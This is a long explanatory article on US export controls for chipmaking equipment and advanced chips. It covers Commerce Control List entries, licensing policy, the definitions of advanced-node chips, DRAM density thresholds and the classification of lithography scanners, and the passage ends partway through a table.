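# US export controls on chipmaking equipment: Commerce Control List groups 3B, 3C, 3D and 3E

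## How the Commerce Control List classifies chipmaking equipment

US export controls on chipmaking equipment require companies to get the US government's permission before they send certain chipmaking machines, or related materials, software and technical knowledge, to certain countries. China is the main target. The controls took roughly their present shape in October 2022, and their stated aim is to keep China from producing the advanced chips used in artificial intelligence (AI) systems, supercomputers and modern weapons. Separate rules restrict the sale of such chips to China.

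Chipmaking machines appear on the Commerce Control List, the US government's list of civilian and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) whose export may need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the list. The list is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which also determine which buyers are off limits and when US law applies to machines made abroad.

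### The law behind the list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. Congress made it US policy to restrict exports that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country to the detriment of US security. It also included protecting human rights among the foreign-policy aims that export controls may serve. BIS relies on both grounds in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024), the last big revision of the equipment rules.

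The Act lets BIS bring new controls into force without asking the public first. Most of these documents are therefore labeled "interim final rule", meaning that the rule takes effect, companies send objections over the following weeks, and BIS answers them in a later rule. BIS took a year to answer the objections to its October 2022 rule.

BIS regulates exports, which leave the United States; re-exports, which go from one foreign country to another; and in-country transfers, which change the end use or end user inside one foreign country. A Chinese fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) makes an in-country transfer if it sells a machine to another fab in China, but not if it keeps a new machine in a warehouse and later installs it as planned.

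### Reading a code

Every entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* (part 738 of the EAR) explains these codes. In 3B001, the 3 stands for electronics, one of ten categories numbered from 0 (mostly nuclear materials) to 9 (aerospace and propulsion). The B stands for a product group, and 001 is the individual entry.

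All ten categories have the same five groups:

- A: equipment, assemblies and components. In electronics this includes the chips themselves.
- B: equipment for testing, inspection and production.
- C: materials.
- D: software.
- E: technology, meaning the technical knowledge that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item.

"Category 3B" is everyday shorthand for "Category 3, product group B", and 3C, 3D and 3E work the same way. Letters and numbers after a full stop identify a paragraph within the entry. For example, 3B001.c covers etching machines, and 3B001.c.4 covers one particular kind. Two machines in the same entry can face quite different licence rules if they fall under different paragraphs. An item that falls under the EAR but fits no entry is labelled EAR99, according to the introduction to *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online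 edition of federal regulations.

The digits also roughly indicate who agreed to the control. Numbers from 000 to 099 are national security entries, which mostly follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty governments that maintain a common list of arms and dual-use goods. Numbers from 900 to 979 are "plurilateral" controls, which the United States and a smaller set of partners apply without waiting for the whole group. Numbers from 990 to 999 are controls that the United States applies alone. The plurilateral range is fairly new. Before BIS amended part 738 in September 2024, it treated a leading 9 as the mark of a control that the United States applied alone.

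The numbering is misleading for 3B001, the most important entry. Its number puts it in the Wassenaar range, but it mixes Wassenaar controls with controls that BIS introduced itself. Paragraph 3B001.a.2, on equipment for growing crystal layers, has Wassenaar wording, and in December 2024 BIS added the word "oxygen" to it to follow a Wassenaar revision. Paragraph 3B001.a.4, on equipment for growing silicon and silicon germanium, comes from BIS's own rule of October 2023. Companies had complained that BIS should have won Wassenaar approval before imposing controls of this sort. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) conceded that no multilateral regime yet covered the new items, but replied that the security concerns were too urgent to wait and that it was acting in anticipation of Wassenaar adoption. Adoption could take a long time because Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member.

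### When an exporter needs a licence

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, which for chipmaking tools are often national security, regional stability and anti-terrorism. Normally the exporter looks up each reason on the Commerce Country Chart, a grid with countries down the side and reasons along the top. An X in the destination country's row under that reason means the exporter needs a licence.

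BIS illustrates this with an imaginary entry, 2A000, and a $10,000 shipment to Chad. Chad has an X in the relevant national security column but none in the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough to require a licence, so the exporter must apply for one or find a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. The exception for low-value shipments doesn't apply because its limit for this entry is $5,000.

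The chart hardly matters for the most advanced chipmaking tools, because most of the paragraphs on deposition, etching and lithography machines in 3B001 refer the exporter to two sections of the EAR that name the destinations directly, as Macau and Country Group D:5. Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it includes China. Macau is listed separately because it is a special administrative region of China, and BIS saw a risk that goods would travel on from there to the mainland. When BIS extended the tool controls from China and Macau to the whole group in October 2023, it added 21 countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The group's membership changes from time to time. Cambodia was removed in February 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls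 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

A licence requirement still allows exports that BIS approves, and BIS states in advance what policy it will use to review applications. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse. A presumption of denial reverses that default, and a case-by-case review starts with no stated presumption.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips beside the processor in most AI chips, can fall under either presumption. For shipments of HBM to China, BIS presumes approval if neither the recipient nor its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, and denial otherwise. It would therefore presume approval for a Korean-owned packaging plant in China and denial for a Chinese-owned one. BIS reviews other items case by case, such as the machines in 3B001.c.4, which etch deep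 holes for wiring stacked chips together. They get this review only if the sale doesn't also fall under one of the separate rules on end uses and end users, as a sale to a fab that makes advanced chips does.

### From bare wafer to finished chip

The lettered paragraphs of 3B001 look arbitrary to a reader who doesn't know how a fab works. A fab builds chips one layer at a time on silicon wafers, which are 300 mm across in modern plants. Most layers go through some version of the same cycle.

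The fab first deposits a thin film of insulator, metal, or more silicon crystal on the wafer. It then coats the film with a light-sensitive material called photoresist. A lithography machine prints a pattern into the photoresist with ultraviolet light, and a developer washes part of the photoresist away, which uncovers parts of the film. An etching machine then removes the uncovered parts. For advanced chips, it has to cut almost straight down because the features are narrow and deep, and sloping walls would spoil them.

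Some layers also need doping, which adds foreign atoms to the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The atoms have little effect until the fab heats the wafer, a step called annealing. Too much heat makes them drift out of place, so the machines for advanced chips hold their peak temperature for only milliseconds. The fab also cleans the wafer repeatedly between steps, and must dry it carefully because the surface tension of an evaporating liquid can pull down tall, thin structures. Inspection machines check for defects and measure overlay, the alignment error between one printed layer and another, in nanometres.

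After many rounds of this, the wafer is full of chips and packaging can begin. This involves cutting the chips apart, connecting them to external circuits and enclosing them. Packaging has become demanding for AI chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), for example, is a stack of memory chips connected through tiny holes in the silicon called through-silicon vias.

The table lists the main entries for each step, using the paragraph letters in BIS's December 2024 rule. The right-hand column lists the entries with lighter controls.

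| Step | What the machine does | 3B001, 3B002, 3B903 | 3B993, 3B994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Adds a thin film or grows crystal | 3B001.a, 3B001.d | 3B993.d |
| Print | Puts the pattern into the coating | 3B001.f; also 3B001.r, for tools that improve patterns from extreme ultraviolet machines | 3B993.f |
| Etch | Removes the bare material | 3B001.c | 3B993.c |
| Dope | Puts foreign atoms into the silicon | 3B001.b | 3B993.b, 3B994.b |
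| Heat | Activates the foreign atoms, or makes metal flow into gaps | none | 3B993.o |
| Clean | Removes residue and oxide, dries the wafer | 3B001.p | 3B993.p |
| Inspect | Finds defects, measures shapes and overlay | 3B002, 3B903 | 3B993.q, 3B994.q |
| Package | Etches and uncovers the holes for stacked chips | 3B001.c.3, 3B001.c.4 | none |

Entries 3B991 and 3B992 cover more ordinary production and test equipment, which BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. An exporter has to rule out the stricter entries before classifying an item under either one.

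BIS controls more than lithography machines because a fab can partly make up for a weaker one with better tools elsewhere. In multipatterning, a fab prints a single layer in several passes to get finer lines than one exposure allows. BIS points out that this lets older lithography machines produce advanced chips. The passes have to line up, which requires precise overlay measurement, and the process relies heavily on dense carbon films that hold the pattern during etching. If BIS controlled only lithography, any fab that could buy good deposition, etching and measuring equipment could still use this method.

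### How the present entries came about

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued a rule that created 3B090 for chipmaking tools it regarded as essential to advanced production. The rule also created 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Entry 3B090 applied to China, and BIS added Macau in January 2023.

The stated rationale has changed little since then. It starts from Military-Civil Fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. BIS argues that advanced chips would help China's military with AI for planning and logistics, with autonomous weapons, and with the calculations used to design weapons, including nuclear, chemical and biological ones. It also says the same chips support mass surveillance. The controls cover chipmaking tools because a country that can produce such chips no longer has to buy them.

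By December 2024 BIS was also concerned about China's reaction to the controls. China was funding domestic toolmakers and building additional facilities as alternative suppliers, and BIS presented the new restrictions as a response to Beijing's plan for an "independent and controllable" chip industry. It tied that plan to the Communist Party's goal of a world-class military by 2049. BIS seems to make a stronger case that advanced chips could help an army than that they already do. The preamble to the December rule has no estimate of how much of China's advanced output goes to military users. The missing estimate matters less if one accepts BIS's reading of Military-Civil Fusion, under which any civilian fab is a potential military supplier.

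The first overhaul came in October 2023, after 43 sets of public comments. BIS abolished 3B090 and moved its contents into 3B001 and 3B002, on the grounds that companies and governments around the world already used those codes. It extended the licence requirement to all of D:5 and added more types of tool. It also defined "advanced-node integrated circuit", using density and structure to determine which chips count as advanced. Some small wording changes also mattered. In one paragraph on depositing metal, BIS replaced "capable of" with "equipment designed for", which leaves out machines that can do the work but weren't designed for it.

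Two smaller rules followed in 2024. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected errors in the October 2023 texts. In September, BIS added controls to match those of partner countries, including entry 3B903, which covers certain scanning electron microscopes that make images of chips.

The December 2024 rule was much larger. It took effect on 2 December, though exporters had until the end of the month to comply with most of it. BIS created eight entries: two for tools (3B993 and 3B994), three for the matching software and three for the matching technology. It also added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the list, tightened the definition of advanced memory chips, and claimed authority over many more foreign-made tools.

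BIS also sorted the tools by how closely they are tied to advanced production. It moved seven kinds of equipment from 3B001 to 3B993, including the less advanced of the controlled lithography machines, the annealing tools and some of the cleaning tools. It reasoned that fabs also use these machines to make older kinds of chip, so requiring a licence for the whole of China, with a presumption of denial, would go too far. The controls under 3B993 and 3B994 depend largely on who the buyer is. The paragraphs BIS added or revised in 3B001 now cover tools that are used only for advanced production or designed for it, and these need a licence for any buyer in China.

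Since then, BIS has focused more on chips than on chipmaking tools. In January 2025, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set new checks for the foundries and packaging firms that handle advanced chips. A year later, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed a deadline in a note to 3A090, which also covers chips.

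The tool entries probably still date, in substance, from December 2024. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reviewed BIS's main actions from January 2025 to June 2026 and mentions no amendment to them, though that omission is weak evidence. Paragraph 3B001.f.6 may be an exception, because it appears in recent headings of the software and technology entries 3D992 and 3E992 but BIS did not discuss it in the December 2024 preamble. An exporter would check the entry itself in the eCFR. As of the 12 August 2026 edition, the volume that contains the list was last amended on 7 August.

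## What the rules mean by an advanced-node chip

Many of the controls depend on what a fab makes as well as which tool it wants to buy. They are strictest for fabs that produce "advanced-node integrated circuits" (advanced-node chips). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first defined the term in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), where it described its method as a "scalpel approach" that would restrict sensitive technology without unduly interfering with ordinary trade.

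The current definition is in part 772 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*. A chip is advanced-node if it meets any one of these tests:

- Logic: it has non-planar transistors, or a production "technology node" of 16/14 nm or less.
- NAND flash memory: it has 128 layers or more.
- Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM): it has a memory cell area of less than 0.0026 square micrometres (µm²), a memory density greater than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die. A die is the piece of silicon that becomes one chip.

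The definition applies to part 734 of the EAR, which covers when US law reaches foreign-made items, and part 744, which covers end uses and end users. An exporter needs it to work out what kind of fab the buyer runs. Classifying the tool comes first and doesn't require the definition, because entries such as 3B001 have their own technical thresholds.

### Logic and flash memory

Logic chips, such as processors, do calculations using transistors. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one part, the gate, controls the current through another part, the channel. In a planar transistor, the channel lies flat in the surface of the silicon and the gate sits on top of it. This design worked well for decades, but as channels got shorter, the gate could no longer fully block the current, and some leaked through even when the switch was off.

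Chipmakers solved this by giving the gate more contact with the channel. In a fin field-effect transistor, or FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin, and the gate covers three sides of it. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel consists of thin sheets or wires, and the gate surrounds each one. The EAR definition doesn't mention either type, but a separate Commerce Department regulation gives both as examples of "post-planar" transistors.

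The other half of the logic test uses the node, the name of a generation of manufacturing process. Node names once roughly matched a dimension on the chip, such as the length of the gate. Companies later kept reducing the number with each generation, whether or not any particular dimension shrank to match. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, spaced its tightest wires 64 nm apart in both its 20 nm and its 16 nm process. The main change between the two was from planar transistors to FinFETs. Intel's rival process had wires 52 nm apart and was called 14 nm, which is why people write "16/14" for this generation.

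BIS defines node names by reference to a figure in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast of how chip technology will develop. A fab therefore can't avoid the definition just by calling its process 17 nm.

The transistor test probably decides most cases anyway. Anyone can check a chip's transistor type by cutting the chip open and looking at it under an electron microscope. The test also covers some chips with larger node numbers. Intel introduced FinFETs at 22 nm in 2011, and a fab making those chips today would count as advanced, while a fab making TSMC's planar 20 nm chips would not.

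The test for NAND flash, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, is much simpler. BIS counts the layers of memory cells, because manufacturers increase capacity mainly by adding layers. A limit on line width would miss most of that progress.

### Why BIS changed the DRAM test twice

DRAM is a computer's working memory. It holds each bit in a cell made of one transistor and one capacitor, at the point where two wires cross. In October 2022, BIS set the threshold for advanced DRAM at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern.

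The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the 18 nm half-pitch test for DRAM in December 2024. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) explains that a fab could pack in far more memory without reaching an 18 nm half-pitch, by using a more compact cell layout or stacking dies. The test also missed HBM, the type of DRAM that matters most for AI. BIS replaced the test with two alternatives: a cell area below 0.0019 µm² or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

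Both numbers came from the roadmap's figures for DRAM with an 18 nm half-pitch. The first is easy to reproduce. In the usual compact layout, a cell takes up the area of six squares, each one half-pitch wide:

6 × (18 nm)² = 1,944 nm² ≈ 0.0019 µm²

If cells of that size covered the whole die, a square millimetre would hold about 0.51 gigabits. The threshold of 0.288 therefore corresponds to cells filling a little over half of the die. The rest holds the circuits that read and write them.

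In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the roadmap's "18 nm half-pitch" was a theoretical model, and that the DRAM chips the industry made at that level had larger cells and lower density. It changed the thresholds to a cell area of 0.0026 µm² and a density of 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, and added the test for through-silicon vias. By the six-squares formula, the new cell area corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm.

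BIS presented this as a clarification of what it had always meant. It also tightened the December definition, since BIS acknowledged that the change would bring in DRAM facilities that the earlier definition had left out. Exporters had to follow the looser December figures from 31 December 2024, and the replacements from 31 January 2025.

### Working out memory density

An exporter calculates the density of a single die by dividing the die's capacity in gigabits by its area. For a stack of dies, the exporter divides the total capacity by the stack's footprint, or by the package's area if the stack is packaged. The table applies this to four examples, using round-number assumptions for the areas, not measurements of particular products.

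| Example | Capacity (gigabits) | Assumed area (mm²) | Density (gigabits per mm²) | Above 0.288 (December 2024)? | Above 0.20 (current)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older ordinary die | 16 | 100 | 0.16 | No | No |
| Newer ordinary die | 16 | 70 | 0.23 | No | Yes |
| One die for an HBM stack | 16 | 110 | 0.15 | No | No |
| HBM stack of eight such dies | 128 | 110 | 1.16 | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary 16-gigabit die meets the current density test for an advanced-node chip if it is smaller than 80 mm². Under the December test, it would have had to be smaller than about 56 mm². A die that is below the density limit can still be advanced-node because of its cell area.

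Stacking multiplies capacity without increasing the footprint, so even two of the HBM dies in the table would exceed the current limit once stacked. A single die doesn't exceed it, so the limit alone would miss a fab that makes the dies but leaves the stacking to another company. That fab still counts as advanced under the via test, because HBM dies typically have several thousand through-silicon vias.

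In December 2024, BIS set the threshold in gigabits but told exporters, in an explanatory note, to measure capacity in gigabytes, which are eight times larger. Under a literal reading of the note, the HBM stack in the table would have had a density of 0.145, about half the December threshold, even though HBM was one of the main things BIS wanted to catch. The January rule changed "gigabytes" in the note to "gigabits", and the current text is consistent.

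### Deciding whether a fab is advanced

The definition describes chips, and the end-use rule applies it to the chips a facility produces. A fab that makes planar 28 nm logic chips therefore doesn't count as advanced just because its tools could also make 7 nm chips.

*BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists warning signs that oblige an exporter to investigate. If there are none, the exporter can generally rely on what the customer says. Red Flag 20 applies when a non-advanced fab orders equipment designed for advanced-node production that it wouldn't need at its stated production level. Red Flag 23 applies when a customer requests service for a tool that has been altered since export for a more advanced use. An exporter that can't explain the mismatch and proceeds anyway risks liability for knowingly breaking the rules. BIS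 usually treats deliberate ignorance as an aggravating factor.

A fab can also change what it makes after the tools arrive. BIS planned for this in a licence exception it created in December 2024. The exception lets certain fabs on the Entity List (the US list of named organisations to which exports need a special licence) buy some older equipment if they don't currently make advanced-node chips. The exporter must notify BIS within one business day of learning that a fab has switched to advanced production, and confirm every year that the installed equipment isn't being used for it. Only one organisation was eligible at first.

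If a fab runs an old 28 nm line and a new FinFET line in the same building, a tool for either line faces the same end-use rule. According to the National Law Review, the EAR define a "facility" as a building or outdoor area where people use something built or installed for a particular purpose, so the whole building is a facility where advanced-node production occurs. If the lines were in separate, unconnected buildings, only the one with the FinFET line would count as advanced, which gives companies a reason to keep old and new production apart.

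A facility includes more than the clean room where wafers are processed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) that the term also covers places that do late-stage product engineering, and research fabs that may not manufacture in volume. It was less clear about a research fab that makes only prototypes and can't do serial production. The EAR class prototypes and pilot runs as "development", but whether this part of the definition applies depends on whether the facility does "production". BIS told the company that raised the question to submit the details for an advisory opinion, a formal answer about a particular case. If prototypes don't count, a company might be able to do a lot of work on a new process before its research fab becomes an advanced one.

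The last case is a building that makes advanced-node chips and is joined by a bridge, tunnel or other connection to a building that makes older ones. Under Red Flag 27, which BIS added in December 2024, BIS treats the two buildings as a single facility. The only exception the guidance gives is when BIS issues an advisory opinion confirming that the second building's production isn't advanced-node.

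Wafers go through hundreds of steps, and automated carriers can move them between buildings. Without this red flag, a company could do some of the steps for its advanced chips in the "old" building and buy the tools for those steps as if the tools were for older chips. In its preamble to the December rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described connections that allow production to run across both buildings. The red flag's wording is broader and might cover even a walkway for staff.

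Red Flag 27 sets a default rule for what counts as one facility, which is odd because the guidance containing it begins by stating that it doesn't change or interpret the EAR. The rule may also miss buildings linked only by truck, since a road probably isn't a physical connection. But if the second building carries out a step in making advanced-node chips, production arguably occurs there too, and the exporter can reach that result without Red Flag 27.

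### How this differs from an "AI chip"

"AI chip" isn't a defined term in these rules, but people generally use it for the processors in entry 3A090. That entry depends on how much computing a chip can do. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Most of a neural network's computation consists of these operations. The bit length is the number of bits in the larger input to the multiplication. A chip that can do 150 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800.

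Paragraph 3A090.a covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, so a chip with a TPP of 1,600 meets this test if its die is no larger than about 270 mm². Paragraph 3A090.b covers a band of less powerful chips. Both paragraphs exempt chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800.

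Advanced-node chips and chips covered by 3A090 are overlapping but different categories. Phone processors with FinFETs and 128-layer flash memory are advanced-node chips, but they normally fall outside 3A090. A planar 28 nm chip with a TPP of 4,800 would fall under 3A090.a even though it isn't an advanced-node chip, but it would probably be too large and use too much power to be worth making.

The definitions overlap in one place, because performance density counts only the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors, including any memory built into those dies but not separate HBM. HBM has its own paragraph, 3A090.c, which applies above 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre. Here the unit really is gigabytes. If the 110 mm² stack in the table could transfer 460 gigabytes per second, its bandwidth density would be about 4.2.

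Since January 2025, the manufacturing node has also served as a stand-in for performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worried that shell companies would order AI chips from foreign fabs and lie about what the chips could do. A fab may be unable to work out a chip's performance from the design, and its contract may forbid it to look, but it always knows which node it used. BIS therefore presumes that any logic chip with non-planar transistors or a node of 16/14 nm or less is a 3A090.a data-centre chip when the fab or packaging company wants to export it.

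The exporter can overcome the presumption in three ways. A designer that BIS has approved or authorised can vouch for the chip's performance. The fab can package the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries and attest that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Or an approved packaging company can give the same attestation. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. An earlier red flag used 50 billion transistors, but BIS had found that chips with fewer could still reach the 3A090 thresholds.

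Designers based in Taiwan and certain partner countries have had an easier route, which lets them vouch for their chips before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved them as designers. They originally had until April 2026 to apply for approval, but BIS has extended the deadline to 31 December 2026. After that date, an applicant can keep its authorised status for only 180 days.

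## Lithography machines

The lithography machine determines the smallest pattern a fab can print in one pass. ASML, a Dutch company, makes most of the advanced machines and is the only one selling machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Its main rivals are Nikon and Canon, both Japanese. BIS classifies most lithography machines by the size of the finest detail they can print and how accurately they place one pattern on top of another.

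### How a scanner prints a pattern

The standard lithography machine is a scanner. It holds a mask (or reticle), a plate that carries the pattern for one layer at four times its final size. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) light from a laser passes through the mask, and a lens shrinks the image onto the photoresist. The scanner lights one narrow strip of the mask at a time and moves the mask and wafer in opposite directions until the strip has crossed the whole pattern. This exposes one field, which measures up to 26 by 33 mm and may contain one large chip or many small ones. A 300 mm wafer fits roughly 80 to 100 fields, and a machine that processes 275 wafers an hour exposes them all in about 13 seconds.

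Diffraction limits how fine the pattern can be. Closely spaced lines on the mask split the light into several beams, and the closer the lines, the farther apart the beams spread. The lens has to collect at least two neighbouring beams to reproduce the lines. If it collects only one, the light exposes the wafer evenly and the lines don't appear.

A manufacturer can therefore use a shorter wavelength, which spreads less, or a lens that collects light over a wider angle. Numerical aperture (NA) measures that angle. It can't exceed 1 in air, and the maximum for ASML's "dry" scanner, which has air under the lens, is 0.93 according to the *TWINSCAN NXT:1470* product page. An immersion scanner has water under the lens, which raises the limit to about 1.44. Immersion lenses reach up to 1.35, the highest NA in the industry according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* page.

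Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of tin. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum, use mirrors instead of lenses, and reflect the light off the mask. The standard models have a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but the short wavelength lets them print finer detail than machines with larger apertures and longer wavelengths.

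### The resolution formula

BIS combines wavelength and aperture into a "minimum resolvable feature size" (MRF):

MRF = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

K stands for everything else that affects the result, such as the angle of the illumination and the quality of the photoresist. The pseudonymous industry veteran Lithos Graphien (2023), in *Litho World & Commerce*, points out that engineers normally start with the feature size set by the chip design and work out how small K has to be. BIS instead fixes K and calculates the feature size, so the result depends heavily on the K it chooses.

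| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | MRF if K = 0.35 (nm) | MRF if K = 0.25 (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 | 0.93 | 73 | 52 |
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 50 | 36 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 14 | 10 |

The threshold in 3B001 is a minimum resolvable feature size of 45 nm or less. At K = 0.35, an immersion scanner has a calculated feature size of 50 nm and does not meet the threshold. A 193 nm machine would need a numerical aperture of 1.5 to meet it, which is more than water immersion allows. At K = 0.25, the same scanner has a calculated feature size of 36 nm, and any 193 nm machine with an aperture above about 1.07 meets the threshold. Dry scanners do not meet it at either value of K.

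The US list used a K value of 0.35 until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed it to 0.25 in its October 2023 rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS introduced an overlay test in the same paragraph. When it explained the paragraph, BIS mentioned the overlay test but not the new K, even though the test would have applied to no machine on the market with K at 0.35.

The 0.35 predates the October 2022 rule, though Graphien blames that rule for it and treats it as an error by the Commerce Department. The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1 of 20 October 2021*, published in January 2022, has the same threshold and the same K. So does the earlier US entry, as copied in the distributor Westcon-Comstor's undated *Annex a ECCN categories*. The EU and US lists both followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members may well have meant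 to leave immersion scanners out.

A K of 0.25 has a physical meaning: it is the theoretical limit for a single exposure. In the best case, the two beams that the lens needs arrive at its opposite edges. The gap between them (as a difference in the sines of their angles) is the wavelength divided by the pitch, the distance from one line to the next. The lens can accept a gap of up to twice its numerical aperture:

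wavelength ÷ pitch = 2 × NA, so half-pitch = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ NA

Real machines get close to this. ASML lists a resolution of 38 nm for its TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di immersion scanner, which corresponds to a K of 0.27.

### Multipatterning and overlay

An immersion scanner with a resolution of 38 nm can't print lines with a pitch below 76 nm in one exposure. Fabs have nevertheless used multipatterning on these machines to make 7 nm chips, whose tightest wires have a pitch of around 40 nm. In the simplest version of multipatterning, the fab puts every other line on one mask and the remaining lines on another. It prints and etches the first set, coats the wafer again, and prints the second set in the gaps.

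This only works if the second set lands in the right place, so BIS tests overlay as well as resolution. It uses "dedicated chuck overlay", which it also calls "single machine overlay" and defines as the alignment accuracy between a new pattern and an existing one printed by the same machine. A chuck is the table that holds the wafer. ASML's scanners have two, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another, and the test keeps each wafer on the same chuck.

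The journalist René Raaijmakers describes how ASML measures the alignment between layers. The scanner prints a grid of 49 marks in one exposure field, repeats the grid in the next layer, and uses its alignment sensor to compare the marks' positions in the two layers. The best test wafers from a recent model, the NXT:2050i, had maximum errors of 0.7 to 0.8 nm, about the width of three or four silicon atoms.

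Fabs rarely do that well in production. They normally send a wafer to whichever scanner is free, so differences between machines add to the error. According to Graphien, these differences nearly double the error. ASML's figures for newer models show a smaller increase. Overlay rises from 1.6 nm on a single machine to 2.5 nm across matched machines for the NXT:1980Di, and from 0.9 to 1.3 nm for the NXT:2100i, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* page. Heating and etching also distort the wafer between exposures, so overlay on a real product is even worse.

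### What each extra pass costs

The tightest metal layers (levels of a chip's wiring) typically have a pitch of 40 nm in a 7 nm-class process and 28 nm in a 5 nm-class process. With immersion lithography, the fab can split the 40 nm lines between two masks, each with a pitch of 80 nm, but the 28 nm lines need three masks, each with a pitch of 84 nm. The fab also has to cut the long parallel lines into separate wires, and the cuts are often too close together to fit on one mask.

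| Exposures for one layer | 7 nm-class (40 nm pitch) | 5 nm-class (28 nm pitch) |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion, for the lines | 2 | 3 |
| Immersion, for the cuts (estimate) | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Immersion, total | 3 to 4 | 5 to 6 |
| EUV, total | 1 | 1, sometimes 2 |

The 7 nm total agrees with Graphien, who gives three to four passes for a few critical layers and says no one had tried as many with immersion before. In practice, EUV can print lines at pitches down to about 26 nm, so the 28 nm layer is near EUV's limit too.

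Each exposure is quick, but every pass also repeats the coating, developing, etching, cleaning and measuring, and uses up scanner capacity. Suppose a fab processes 40,000 wafers a month and has ten layers that need four passes each. That is 1.6 million exposures a month. A scanner running at 275 wafers an hour for 97% of the time could do about 195,000 a month, so the fab would need about eight scanners for those layers, compared with about two if each layer needed only one pass.

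Splitting a pattern across several exposures also introduces alignment error. If the fab aligns two exposures to the same earlier layer, and each can be off by 2.5 nm, the combined error is about 3.5 nm (2.5 × √2). At a 40 nm pitch, that could shrink the gap between neighbouring lines from about 20 nm to 16.5 nm. At a 28 nm pitch, the same error would take up a quarter of the gap, and a wire too close to its neighbour can short-circuit. Each pass can also cause defects. If every extra pass ruined 1% of the chips, three extra passes on each of ten layers would leave 74% of them usable.

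Fabs can improve overlay by spending more money and time. Graphien lists the main methods: keep a wafer on one scanner for its critical layers, take more alignment measurements, and strip and reprint the photoresist if the first pattern is misaligned. Reprinting is effective because the fab knows exactly how far off the first pattern was. But if a fab has to reprint 30% of its wafers, it needs 30% more scanners.

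A fab can also avoid the problem by using self-aligned patterning. It prints widely spaced lines, deposits a thin film on their sides, and removes the original lines. Two thin walls of film remain for each original line, which doubles the density, and repeating the process doubles it again. The film's thickness sets the spacing, so overlay matters much less for the lines, though the fab still has to align the cuts. The method replaces some of the scanner's work with deposition and etching.

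### Which scanners fall where

The present text, from the Bureau of Industry and Security rule of December 2024, divides scanners as follows:

- 3B001.f.1.a: any scanner with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm. In practice this means EUV, whatever the overlay.
- 3B001.f.1.b: a wavelength of 193 nm or longer, an MRF of 45 nm or less, and single-machine overlay of 1.50 nm or less.
- 3B993.f.1: the same wavelength and MRF, with overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm.

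Until then, both overlay bands were in 3B001, and the less accurate machines had their own paragraph, 3B001.f.1.b.2.b. Whether those machines need a US licence for China now depends largely on the buyer, as with the rest of 3B993. The Netherlands also licenses ASML's exports under its own rules. DUV scanners outside all three paragraphs normally fall under the lightly controlled 3B991.

The table places particular machines by their published overlay.

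| Machine | Type | Single-machine overlay (nm) | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML NXE series | EUV | no test | 3B001.f.1.a |
| ASML NXT:2100i | Immersion | 0.9 | 3B001.f.1.b |
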